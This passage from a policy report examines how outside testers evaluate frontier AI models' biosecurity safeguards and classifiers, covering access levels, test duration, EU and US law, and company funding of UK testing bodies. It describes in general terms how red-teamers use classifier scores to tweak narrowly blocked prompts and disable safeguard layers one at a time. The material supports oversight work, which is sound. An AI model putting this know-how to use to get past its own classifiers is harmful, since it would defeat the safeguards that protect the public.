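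A checklist cannot prevent deliberate deception. McCaslin and colleagues mention that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A company could complete the checklist and still choose the most flattering test, so someone outside the company has to test the safeguards too.

### What outside testers need

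*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what testers need into access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, including from versions without safety training or with classifiers off | An outline of the training data and the company's own tests, plus details of how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
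| AL2 | Further training of the model, and the classifiers' responses to each prompt and answer | How the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | The model's full internal workings and direct access to the classifiers | Full internal reports, the classifiers' thresholds and the results of safeguard tests | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the result |

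The levels are meant for capability tests, but testers of safeguards need much of the same access. A tester who sees only a refusal can't tell whether the attack nearly worked. With the classifier's score, the tester can see that a prompt was narrowly blocked and try a small change. If testers can switch off one layer at a time, they can check whether the others work without it, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. They also need to know about account bans and monitoring, which a short test of the model alone won't reveal.

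A test that finds no weaknesses is more informative the longer it lasts. Five testers working eight hours a day put in 200 hours in one week and 800 in 20 business days. If they find nothing in the week, and weaknesses turn up at a steady average rate, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that finding one takes more than about 67 hours of work on average. If they find nothing in 20 days, that figure rises to about 267 hours. Testers often get little time. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

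During a long test, the developer may change the model, and the testers may end up judging a version that nobody will use. Testers therefore need a chance to check the repaired system, even if this delays the launch. AISI could not do this with GPT-5.5.

Companies have real reasons to limit access. A tester who knows where a classifier is weak could leak the information or misuse it, and one who works for several developers could carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, logs of what each visitor opens, and secure rooms for sensitive documents. They think companies could already offer AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic have provided some of it by giving AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with known weaknesses and classifier scores. No outside tester has yet tried the deepest kind of access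 on a closed model.

Access also depends on the company's consent. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing in April, and published findings six days after the announcement. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, told the paper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But eWeek later reported that Anthropic had withheld a newer model from British testing before release. AISI can publish its results but has no power to demand a model or stop a launch.

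### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest towards giving an outsider that power. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty by demanding information, evaluating models itself, requiring developers to reduce a risk, and restricting a model's availability on the European market or withdrawing it.

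Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring that outside evaluators get "appropriate" access and at least 20 business days for most tests, and that safeguards be assessed under adversarial pressure. A developer that reported only that its model refuses plain questions would therefore fall short. The Code doesn't define "appropriate" precisely, so its meaning will depend on what the Commission accepts.

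OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet the Code. The framework commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI must also justify its decision in writing, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Safety engineers call these conditions defeaters, and if one occurred, OpenAI would have to reconsider. OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but in Europe a regulator can now disagree.

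American rules mostly leave that judgment with the company.

| Rule | Status | Does it reach the adequacy of safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission can enforce the Act since August 2026 | Yes. The Commission can require stronger measures |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force | Mostly disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
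| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Mostly disclosure, on similar lines |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Audits from 2028 | Depends on the standard that auditors apply |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | No enforceable standard. Companies promise internal controls and an outside auditor |

California requires more than publication, because a company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. But this gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises 1,000 hours of red-teaming by skilled outsiders and completes 900, while another promises ten hours and completes them. Only the first company has violated its framework, though it has much better evidence that its safeguards work.

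Audits have the same weakness if the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own rules. An auditor in Illinois could confirm that a developer held every meeting and ran every test it had promised without assessing whether attackers can get past the safeguards. To judge whether the safeguards are good enough, the auditor would need a standard from outside the company. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards could serve as a floor, since any competent tester can check it, although it covers only common static attacks.

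The White House accord depends on companies' goodwill. It also provides for a board committee in each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor who answers to such a committee might restrain hasty executives, but neither the auditor nor the government could use the accord to block a release. When American officials considered Fable 5's safeguards inadequate in June, they used export controls, which were written for a different purpose.

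### Public testers and company money

Governments can judge safeguards only if they employ people who understand the models and the biology. Britain has been building this expertise, partly with help from AI companies. In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit. According to the government text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from companies. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

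The lab's first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times reports that the lab is also meant to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's text gives it no role in testing the companies' safeguards. AISI continues to do that testing and is to receive an extra £120 million under the same package.

The lab could still improve safeguards indirectly. Its scientists will use the most capable models every day in their work on dangerous pathogens, so they will quickly notice when a classifier blocks urgent work. They may also notice when a model gives unexpectedly powerful help. Few evaluators have both the biological skill and the access to see this, and the government can get that access only from the developers.

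But two thirds of the announced resources could come from companies whose products contribute to the problem. Credits also leave the lab less independent than cash would, because it can spend them only on the donor's models. If its researchers concluded that one donor's safeguards were dangerously weak, publishing the finding might put their main research tools at risk. That possibility could make them more cautious even if nobody threatened them.

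AISI has a smaller version of the same problem. The UK government announced that OpenAI was giving £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the more than £27 million available to the project. The money goes to outside researchers working on making AI systems act as intended, not to the staff who test OpenAI's safeguards, but the institute is now testing a company that funds one of its projects.

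People also move between governments and AI companies. Matt Clifford, quoted praising the new lab in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), leads Anthropic's international affairs and used to be the prime minister's adviser on AI. Such moves spread scarce expertise, and banning them would leave governments with fewer people who understand the technology. But they also give officials a reason to stay on good terms with companies that might later employ them.

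The government could reduce these risks by attaching conditions to the help it accepts. The companies could commit several years of credits in advance, with no right to withdraw them after an unwelcome finding. The lab could publish without a donor's approval, apart from a short delay to fix a weakness or remove dangerous details. If ministers later asked the lab to judge safeguards, they could pay for that work entirely with public money and give it to staff whose research doesn't depend on the credits.
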